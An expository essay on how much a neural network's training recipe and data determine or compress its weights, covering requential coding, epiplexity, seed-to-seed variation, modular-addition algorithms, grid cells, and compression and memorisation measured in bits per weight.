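Prequential coding spends most of its bits on details that the network can't learn. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that knows this exactly still needs an average of 0.47 bits to convey each actual toss, and it will need them forever, although it has nothing more to learn. Qiu and colleagues split the expected length of a prequential message into two sums:

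E[L_preq] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ KL(P* ‖ P_t)

H(X_t) is the entropy of batch t, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need. KL(P* ‖ P_t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the current network P_t differs from the true source P*. The first sum keeps growing at the same rate after learning stops.

The improved scheme, *requential coding*, sends a network without sending any particular dataset. The network Bob will end up with is called the "student". Only Alice has the "teacher", which is usually a network of the same design that learns from real data. At each step, the current student generates a long numbered list of possible batches. Bob can generate the same list because he has the same student and random seed. Alice uses the teacher to choose one batch, following a rule that ensures the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.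 She sends Bob only the batch's number, and both train the student on that batch.

If P_i^s is the student at step i and P_i^t the teacher, the message has a length of about

|P_req| ≈ Σ KL(P_i^t ‖ P_i^s)

plus a small overhead for each step. The cost depends on how far the two networks disagree. Suppose that the teacher knows the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the student still expects 50%. Conveying an actual toss with the student's code takes 1 bit, while choosing among the student's own candidates takes about 0.53 bits a toss over a long batch. Once the student has also learned the 90%, an actual toss still takes 0.47 bits, but the choice takes almost none.

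Qiu and colleagues compared prequential and requential coding on models with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or pictures. Requential coding used between ten and a hundred times fewer bits per token. The prequential messages were longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each, so they did not compress the network. The requential messages took less than 4 bits per weight.

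This partly answers Lindsay's question of whether something smaller could replace ImageNet in an account of vision. She was encouraged by generative models, which condense many features of natural images. But such a model is itself a large network, so its weights need describing too. Requential coding avoids this by replacing the data with a list of choices. The list is much shorter than the data, but a reader can't interpret it, because each entry is a number that identifies one batch in an enormous list of batches from a half-trained network.

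The scheme has other limits as a description of existing models. It gives an exact code for the student, not for the teacher. Describing an existing model therefore requires training a student to imitate it, and the student will behave a little differently. The message also only grows, so it includes whatever the student learned and later forgot. Alice's search is impractical, because the number of candidates she must consider doubles with every extra bit of disagreement. Qiu and colleagues therefore show that a short code exists by calculating the message's length without producing it, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

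Even this short code comes mostly from the data. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the code takes close to one bit per weight. A model with a billion weights would need roughly 125 megabytes, while the recipe takes only kilobytes.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, takes running time into account. They call it *epiplexity*. Consider every program that assigns probabilities to some data X and finishes within T steps. Let P* be the one that gives the shortest two-part description:

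P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

The length of the best program, S_T, is the *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second part, H_T, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidates and estimate their lengths by prequential or requential coding. The time limit covers both training the network and using it.

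For a fixed amount of computation, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small pictures. The pictures held the most information, but more than 99% of it, such as exact pixel values, was random to the networks. This matters for the claim that most knowledge of the world is incompressible, because a dataset may be almost entirely incompressible and still contain little that a network could learn. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains.

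The amount of structure also depends on the computing time available. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict, many steps ahead, the state of a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Networks that predicted the final row directly improved gradually with more computation, and their epiplexity rose. They probably learned to recognise moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Above a certain computing budget, a network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the simple rule.

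The automaton thus has a short description that is slow to use and a longer one that is quick to use, and each is better for some observers. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of natural data. A far simpler program might produce the data, for instance by simulating the basic laws of physics, but running it would take more computation than any physical observer could have. If so, facts about balloons are incompressible only for observers with realistic limits on computation, and this is the sense of "incompressible" that matters for people and networks.

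A network can also learn structure that the source of its data doesn't contain. In another experiment, a short program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network saw only part of the table. To predict well, the network had to use the visible part and estimate the missing part from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program never had to estimate anything and its source code contains no method for doing so.

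### Short generators and slow answers

A pseudorandom generator is the clearest case of a short program whose output is hard to describe. It stretches a short seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits that no efficient test can tell apart from random bits. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the generator and the seed are enough to produce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and an epiplexity close to a small constant, so it looks like pure noise to that observer.

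Someone who knows a pseudorandom generator and its seed can reproduce every bit of the output, but still has no summary of it beyond the program itself, because no efficient test could find a pattern in it. With only the output, they could study it for years without discovering the short program that produced it. A short program can therefore produce output about which there is nothing else useful to say.

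Trained weights perform a task, so they aren't noise. The example shows only that a short training program isn't enough to understand the network, and that anyone defending the training recipe needs a further argument.

Running time is a second difference. JAX, a programming library for machine learning, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who wants the millionth number can encrypt 1,000,000 and skip the rest. Each step of training a large network starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut, so recovering the weights from the complete training specification takes a full training run.

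Training a network with N weights on D tokens is usually estimated to take 6ND operations, with two per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which would take about 23 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Once the network is trained, processing one token takes 2N operations, or 16 billion, which the same machine would complete in about 16 microseconds.

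Someone who repeated the training to find out why the model gives a certain answer would get the weights, but would still have to work out how they produce the answer.

### Understanding how data become computation

Lillicrap and Kording have a reply to much of this. They already set the data apart as incompressible, and they hope that people can understand how compact principles turn those data into computation. An immunologist can likewise understand how the body makes antibodies against a new virus without knowing the structure of any particular antibody. Engineers can often use this real understanding to predict roughly what a change will do.

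Accepting the reply means giving up the claim that training compactly describes a particular network. For example, the reason a network mistakes a certain picture of a dog for a cat may depend on the pictures it was trained on, and can't be determined from the recipe alone.

Even complete information about a network and its training doesn't automatically provide an understanding of it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire history of training examples. It still leaves open what it would mean to understand such a network, and asks whether researchers could reach that understanding with far fewer measurements.

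The reply also assumes that people who understand the code understand how data become computation. Stein and Raidl (2026) dispute this in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They distinguish not knowing why a trained network makes its predictions from not knowing why its weights developed as they did during training. Even the designers, who can inspect every training step, may not know the latter. For example, researchers have worked hard to explain *grokking*, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples.

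Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, as happens between runs with different seeds. Training also involves feedback, because each update depends on weights that earlier updates changed. Finally, the course of training is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

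The argument that training is unpredictable applies more strongly to individual weights than to broader features of training, since a system can be unpredictable in detail and still behave regularly on the whole. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but they know that July will be warmer than January in London. The defender's reply is likewise most convincing for properties shared by nearly every network trained with the same recipe, because explaining them doesn't require knowing the weights a particular run produced.

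## How much the recipe predicts about the network it produces

The recipe best predicts the properties that barely change from one training run to the next. Researchers can forecast some of these before training begins, including the best-known example, loss on new data.

### Forecasting the loss

Within one family of architectures, as Simon and colleagues describe, the loss on new data follows a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. A power law in the number of weights N can take the form

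L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1, a tenfold increase in N would multiply the part of the loss above L∞ by about 0.79, and a hundredfold increase by about 0.63. Engineers can therefore train several small networks, fit the constants and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

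The random seed has little effect on a model's final loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained five language models with 300 million weights each, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.008 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.012 bits per token. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced almost as much variation.

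Such forecasts require measurements from trained networks as well as the recipe. The constants depend on the data, and nobody can yet reliably calculate α from a description of the data and the architecture. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the data, superposition and the structure of the task, but Simon and colleagues still list predicting these exponents as an open problem. For now, a scaling law is an observed regularity, as Boyle's law was before physicists had a theory of gases.

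Much of a network's behaviour also can't be predicted from its loss, because the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 answers a certain kind of question, and one network gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 while another gives it 1/1,024. Their losses differ by 9 bits on each such token, but by only 0.0009 bits on average, which is less than a tenth of the ordinary variation between seeds.

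### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that regularities like the scaling laws are the beginnings of a theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would explain from first principles the course of training, the representations a network forms, its final weights and its performance. They expect it to describe mainly aggregate quantities, because they think a theory that tracks every weight of a practical network is almost hopeless.

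Proponents of the argument cite the curvature of the loss as an example. For a bowl-shaped loss L = ½sx², where s is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so the curvature must stay below 2/η for training to settle. When real networks are trained on all their data at every step, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The learning rate therefore predicts this property of a network with millions of weights. For example, a learning rate of 0.02 would give a curvature of about 100.

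A single setting can also determine how a network learns. Experimenters trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, the weights of its hidden units moved a long way and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy", and can analyse both mathematically for very wide networks. Engineers can use the same theory to scale the learning rate with a network's width, so that they can tune it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

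Some broad features of trained networks are similar even across different architectures. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. But how similar two representations look depends on how similarity is measured, and Simon and colleagues note that nobody knows how widely this convergence holds.

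They don't think any of this makes studying trained networks redundant. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A theory of training could establish when features really are directions in the activations, or when a circuit really is located in a few components, and explain how such mechanisms form. But on its own it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They place the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a third level, which they call psychology, and say that learning mechanics is the furthest from it. So the people with the most ambitious plans for a theory of training don't share Lillicrap and Kording's view that researchers should seek understanding in how networks are trained rather than in their weights.

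### Runs that differ only in the seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much networks can differ when they share the same recipe and data. They fine-tuned the language model BERT, which means they trained the already trained network further on a narrower task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times with the same data, changing only the seed. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested them on pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

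D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem *underspecification* and found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. Someone who knew the recipe, the data and the test score for one of McCoy and colleagues' networks still could not have predicted whether it would handle swapped sentences.

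Later studies varied the seed in the main training of language models, with mixed results. *PolyPythias* trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. At the largest size, the loss spiked during training for two of the nine seeds. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how much the finished models' predictions differed, and found that the models from those two seeds differed much more from the rest than the others did from one another. So even a property that the recipe normally fixes can turn out differently in a particular run.

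*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks the same kind of difference through training. At first the models agree because they all assign about equal probability to every token. Their predictions then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never do. This is some reason to expect the choice of seed to matter less as models grow. But agreement is less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as one would expect if training does little to constrain predictions that hardly affect the average loss.

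Variation between seeds also makes it harder to learn what a recipe does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers compared fine-tuning recipes using a single run of each, then repeated one recipe with different seeds. Their test had 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, but the variation between runs was about twice as large. Some of the differences they had been reporting between recipes were too small to detect by comparing single runs.

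Large effects can be far more stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether first training on artificial data improves a language model with 3 billion weights. The researchers trained three pairs of models, with and without this extra stage, using a different seed for each pair. In every category of practical task, the direction of the effect was the same for all three seeds. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, and the models without the extra stage differed from one another by up to 1.6 points. Had the researchers used only one seed, they could have concluded that the stage harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

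Fixing the random seed may not remove the variation between training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models from separate runs differ in which unusual inputs defeat their safeguards, and that models trained from the same seed are only slightly more alike. Differences in rounding between chips are apparently enough to change how training proceeds.

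### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also give the same answer to every input but compute it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Many of the trained networks represent each number t as a point on a circle, (cos wt, sin wt), where w sets the angle between successive numbers. Earlier researchers had found a network that adds the two angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It uses identities such as

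cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and therefore has to multiply the inputs together. Zhong and colleagues found a second method, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the point halfway between 7 and 11 lies towards 9. These directions are opposite, so both points lie on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 6 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, and to find the right line a network needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

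For inputs a and b, the two methods give each possible answer c a score of

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are different sums. The networks make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

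The researchers then varied the architecture gradually. The networks were small transformers, the design behind most language models, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to later steps. The variants ranged from normal attention to a version in which every part of the input always contributed equally. Among the networks with clean circles, the Clock dominated when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary that shifted as the networks became wider. All the networks compared answered every held-out sum correctly, so their accuracy did not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

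This result partly favours the recipe, because someone who knows the attention setting and the width can often predict which method a network will use. But researchers found the boundary between methods by examining trained networks, and the prediction covers only networks with clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

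McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of a method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that best fits all the groups. The sets are only approximate because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

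Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, including the supposed Clock and Pizza designs. They recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most, and the distributions for the Clock and Pizza designs were almost the same. In both, neurons tended to respond most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. They also found that the first layer of an original Clock network published by Zhong's team had the same disc-shaped pattern as a Pizza network's. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

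If they are right, the task and the broad design determine more of the algorithm than Zhong and colleagues thought. But one of the four architectures still represented the inputs differently, as a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of different circles a network uses depends on its design. For sums modulo 59, a network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs uses 29, while networks with extra layers or a learned representation use far fewer. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Both teams also had to study the weights and activations of trained networks to find the common method, which nobody had worked out from the recipe.

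### Do grid cells follow from the task?

Grid cells have been the most contested test for neuroscientists who explain brain circuits by objective, learning rule and architecture. A *grid cell* fires whenever a rat exploring a room reaches one of many points that together form a regular triangular lattice. These cells help animals keep track of their position by adding up their own movements, a process called *path integration*. Several groups trained networks to do this and reported that some of the units came to behave like grid cells. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, argues that this result follows from the task together with one biological constraint, that firing rates cannot be negative. If so, a short recipe would explain a very unusual firing pattern in the brain.

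For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, learning rules, settings and seeds. They favoured combinations close to those that had worked before, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored high enough. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units.

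Whether grid cells appeared depended on the format in which the networks were trained to output their position. None appeared when the output was ordinary coordinates or units that each responded to a single round patch of the room. They appeared when each unit's patch had a ring of inhibition around it, which real place cells (neurons that fire at particular locations) do not have. The width of the patch also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the model did not predict that spacing. Even under conditions in which theory led them to expect grid cells, Schaeffer and colleagues found that only one of 1,086 runs did better than their benchmark, and two others with the same settings but different seeds did not.

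Sorscher's group replied that their theory already specified which outputs would work, and that the result was robust to the width of the patches. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that this test covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, using networks as large as those in the reply, the grid cells were again sensitive to the width. They also argued that a theory about the form of the outputs is not a theory of path integration, because networks that perform no path integration can develop grid-like units when they learn the same outputs.

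Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, find more agreement in the field than the dispute suggests. They don't think the need for particular settings rules out the explanation, since the brain might use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. In their view, path integration explains why neighbouring grid cells share the same lattice, shifted but not rotated, which the form of the outputs alone does not explain. They conclude that networks reliably develop grid cells when they must path-integrate and represent position well under biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates, though the exact constraints remain unclear. Path integration is therefore part of the explanation, but the original short recipe left out much of what produced the grid cells.

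*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports units with grid-like firing in networks from every seed tried. But one change to the model cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and hiding more of the input removed the grid pattern.

Even when a trained network develops grid cells, they may not do what they seem to do in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe networks in which other units, which fire in parallel bands across the room, carry out the path integration, and the networks can keep track of position without their grid cells. Evidence suggests that the brain's grid cells take part in this calculation, along with cells that also respond to the direction of movement. Researchers could know that a recipe produces a familiar pattern of activity and still be wrong about the mechanism, as they learned by examining the trained networks.

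The recipe and data usually determine the properties of a network that affect the objective on most inputs, including its average loss and some broad features of its representations. When different algorithms give nearly the same loss, which one the network learns depends on details of the architecture, the settings and the seed rather than on the objective. These details also affect how the network behaves on unusual inputs. Researchers currently have to examine or test the trained network, in general, to find out which algorithm it learned and how it behaves on those inputs.

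## How far the weights can be compressed

Lillicrap and Kording's third premise is that most of what a network learns is incompressible and stored in its weights. Engineers constantly test this for commercial reasons, since halving a model's memory use can double the work a given set of chips does. Their methods are lossy, so a figure for the memory saved means little unless the remaining accuracy is reported with it.

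### Deleting, rounding and imitating

*Pruning* sets some weights to zero, which removes their connections. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite evidence that engineers can remove about half of a model's weights and run it roughly twice as fast on chips built for the purpose. Removing half the weights shrinks the file by slightly less than half, because the file must also record which weights remain. If the zeros in a 16-bit model follow no particular pattern, the positions take one bit per weight and the remaining values take eight on average, so the total falls from 16 bits per weight to 9. Pruning is done on a finished network, though some researchers train networks to have few non-zero weights from the start.

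*Quantization* keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a small number of levels. With 16 levels, each weight takes four bits. A code that gives shorter strings to more common levels saves more. For example, if a network uses four levels with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average is 1.75 bits per weight instead of 2. In 2024, Meta roughly halved the memory its Llama language models need by quantizing them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that language models keep much of their usefulness, though not all of it, even below two bits per weight, which is more than an eightfold saving from 16 bits.

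*Low-rank factorization* replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thinner ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights. Two tables of 4,096 by 1,024 hold half as many, but at a width of 2,048 they hold as many as the original, so the method helps only if the original table is very redundant. In their tests, Urdshals and colleagues leave the first and last layers alone and never factorize two neighbouring layers. Halving the tables in the layers they do factorize would shrink a model by at most about a quarter.

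*Distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network has its own weights, so distillation shortens the description of the larger network's function but not of its weights. Urdshals and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which they say came close to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published either model's size, so outsiders can't calculate the reduction in size.

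Most of these figures date from 2021 to 2024, and Urdshals and colleagues suspect that companies have better methods they haven't published.

### Training along random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few adjustable numbers a network needs. They kept all the weights but let training move them only along a limited number of random directions:

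θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, P is a fixed random table with one column for each direction, and z is a list of d numbers learned in training. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two seeds, so the seeds and the d numbers describe the finished network completely. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value of d the *intrinsic dimension*.

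"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" illustrates the idea with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. The only requirement is that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which the weights can move and still meet the requirement. Training along ten random directions is enough to solve the problem.

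For real tasks the results varied enormously:

| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional (reuses weights across the picture) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

The first network shrinks from 793 kilobytes to 3.2. When Li and colleagues varied the width and depth of such networks, the number of weights changed by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight was redundant. When the labels were random, leaving nothing to learn except the labels themselves, the network needed 3.8 numbers for each label it memorised. Networks are therefore compressible only to the extent that their task has regularities,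 as one would expect from Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

The 90% threshold makes the method look better than a stricter one would. On MNIST it allows the network to misread about one digit in ten, and Li and colleagues found that fully matching a well-tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as there are weights. On the other hand, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a random subspace may contain a good solution that training fails to find. In its experiments, pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable weights than random directions required.

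*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reports that choosing the directions by analysing a training run cut the number needed about tenfold, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a seed can't regenerate directions chosen this way, so the description has to include them, and each one is as long as the full list of weights.

The most extreme results concern fine-tuning. Urdshals and colleagues cite a language model with 335 million weights that researchers adapted to a new task by setting only 200 numbers, again reaching 90% of full performance. Those 200 numbers describe a change to the model, so they are useful only to someone who already has the original 335 million weights. Researchers still mostly find out by trial how many numbers are needed, according to *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026).

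### The limit of 100,000 parameters

Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters. Among the sources they cite is Li and colleagues, whose ImageNet experiment doesn't support that number. It reliably showed only that the intrinsic dimension was above 500,000.

They also mention an exception, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). It describes a pruned network that classifies 60% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and has an effective compressed size of 350 kibibytes. That is 2.9 million bits, or about 90,000 numbers at 32 bits each, so even this exception is close to the rule. The paper also mentions a network that outperforms AlexNet in 0.47 mebibytes, whereas AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights take about 240 megabytes. Much of this saving came from using a different architecture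 with fewer weights, rather than from compressing AlexNet itself.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by combining random directions with quantization. Their ImageNet network takes 46.3 kilobytes. They wanted a mathematical guarantee about performance on new pictures, and such guarantees improve as the description gets shorter, so they chose the size that gave the best guarantee, even if the network was less accurate as a result. The guarantee is that the network misclassifies at most about 94% of new pictures, while guessing among 1,000 categories would misclassify 99.9%. This is an achievement for the theory, but it isn't evidence that an accurate classifier fits in 46 kilobytes.

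None of these results shows an accurate ImageNet classifier compressed to far fewer than 100,000 full-precision numbers. That figure was a fair summary of what engineers had managed, though nobody has proved that it is a limit.

Lotfi and colleagues also repeated the random-label test on CIFAR-10 images. Even after compression, any network that fitted the shuffled labels took up more space than its training data.

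### Why there is anything to remove

Urdshals and colleagues explain the slack with *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving all its outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Consider every setting of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume that these settings fill in the space of all possible weights. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

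V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ, called the *learning coefficient*, measures how fast the volume of equally good weights shrinks as the standard of "good" gets stricter. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, for example where several valleys of good weights cross. If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller. With a squared-error loss, only ten conditions matter in the toy problem, so λ is 5 instead of the 500 it would be without redundancy. Making the standard ten times stricter therefore divides the volume by 100,000 instead of 10^500.

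A large target is quick to describe. If good settings fill 1/1,024 of the space, Alice needs about ten bits to tell Bob where they are. She also needn't be very precise, because n training examples can't distinguish settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n. Using this, Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code with redundancy

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The redundancy R is how many more bits the message takes than it would with a code based on the true source of the data, and O(1) is a remainder that doesn't grow with n. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is about 100 bits for λ = 5, compared with 10,000 bits if all 1,000 weights mattered.

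The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their source exactly, which is at best an approximation for a language model and the text of the internet. It also doesn't provide a practical method, since Alice and Bob would need to calculate the volumes. For ordinary quantization, Urdshals and colleagues offer a less formal argument. Rounding divides the space of weights into small cubes, and a cube should have no more volume than the region of good weights. The number of bits needed per weight is then roughly

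b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 0.001, the formula gives five bits per weight if λ = d/2 and one bit if λ = d/10. It is only a guide, because a cube with a small enough volume may still stick out of a narrow valley.

The researchers tested the idea on Pythia, a family of public language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. At many points in training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.72 bits per token (0.5 in natural-logarithm units). They estimated λ by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss.

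Models with a higher λ needed finer rounding. Over selected stretches of training, a straight-line fit to this relationship accounted for at least 98% of the variation. The relationship was looser for factorization, and for the largest model it flattened out late in training. When the researchers pruned attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text), the results were too irregular to compare.

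This evidence is encouraging, but it is not a strict test. In most of the models λ rose steadily during training, and Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted compressibility against the training step. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and estimates of it change with the procedure's settings. The allowed loss was also generous, at about 60 times the variation between seeds in the experiment described earlier. Still, these models became harder to compress as they trained, as one would expect if training added information to their weights.

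### How many bits a weight holds

Morris and colleagues measured how much information training can put into a network by training small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it has stored.

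As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total amount of information each model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million weights reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Raising the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added precision did not increase storage.

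Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled datasets of facts, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", instead of random tokens. They measured how much knowledge the models stored in a form they could use for other tasks. The models stored at most about 2 bits per weight, even after the weights were quantized to 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain.

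Both numbers depend on the experimental setup. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 3.95 bits per weight when they fine-tuned a whole small model on random tokens, but only 2 to 3.4 when they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Stopping training early lowered the measurements by up to a third. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to memorise random answers to arithmetic questions and measured 0.785 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues call their own figure a lower limit on what a network could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store information.

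Random content limits how far the weights can be compressed. If a network has memorised 25 million random bits, a much shorter file almost certainly can't reproduce them. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights would take 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes uncompressed. Facts at 2 bits per weight would take 2 gigabytes.

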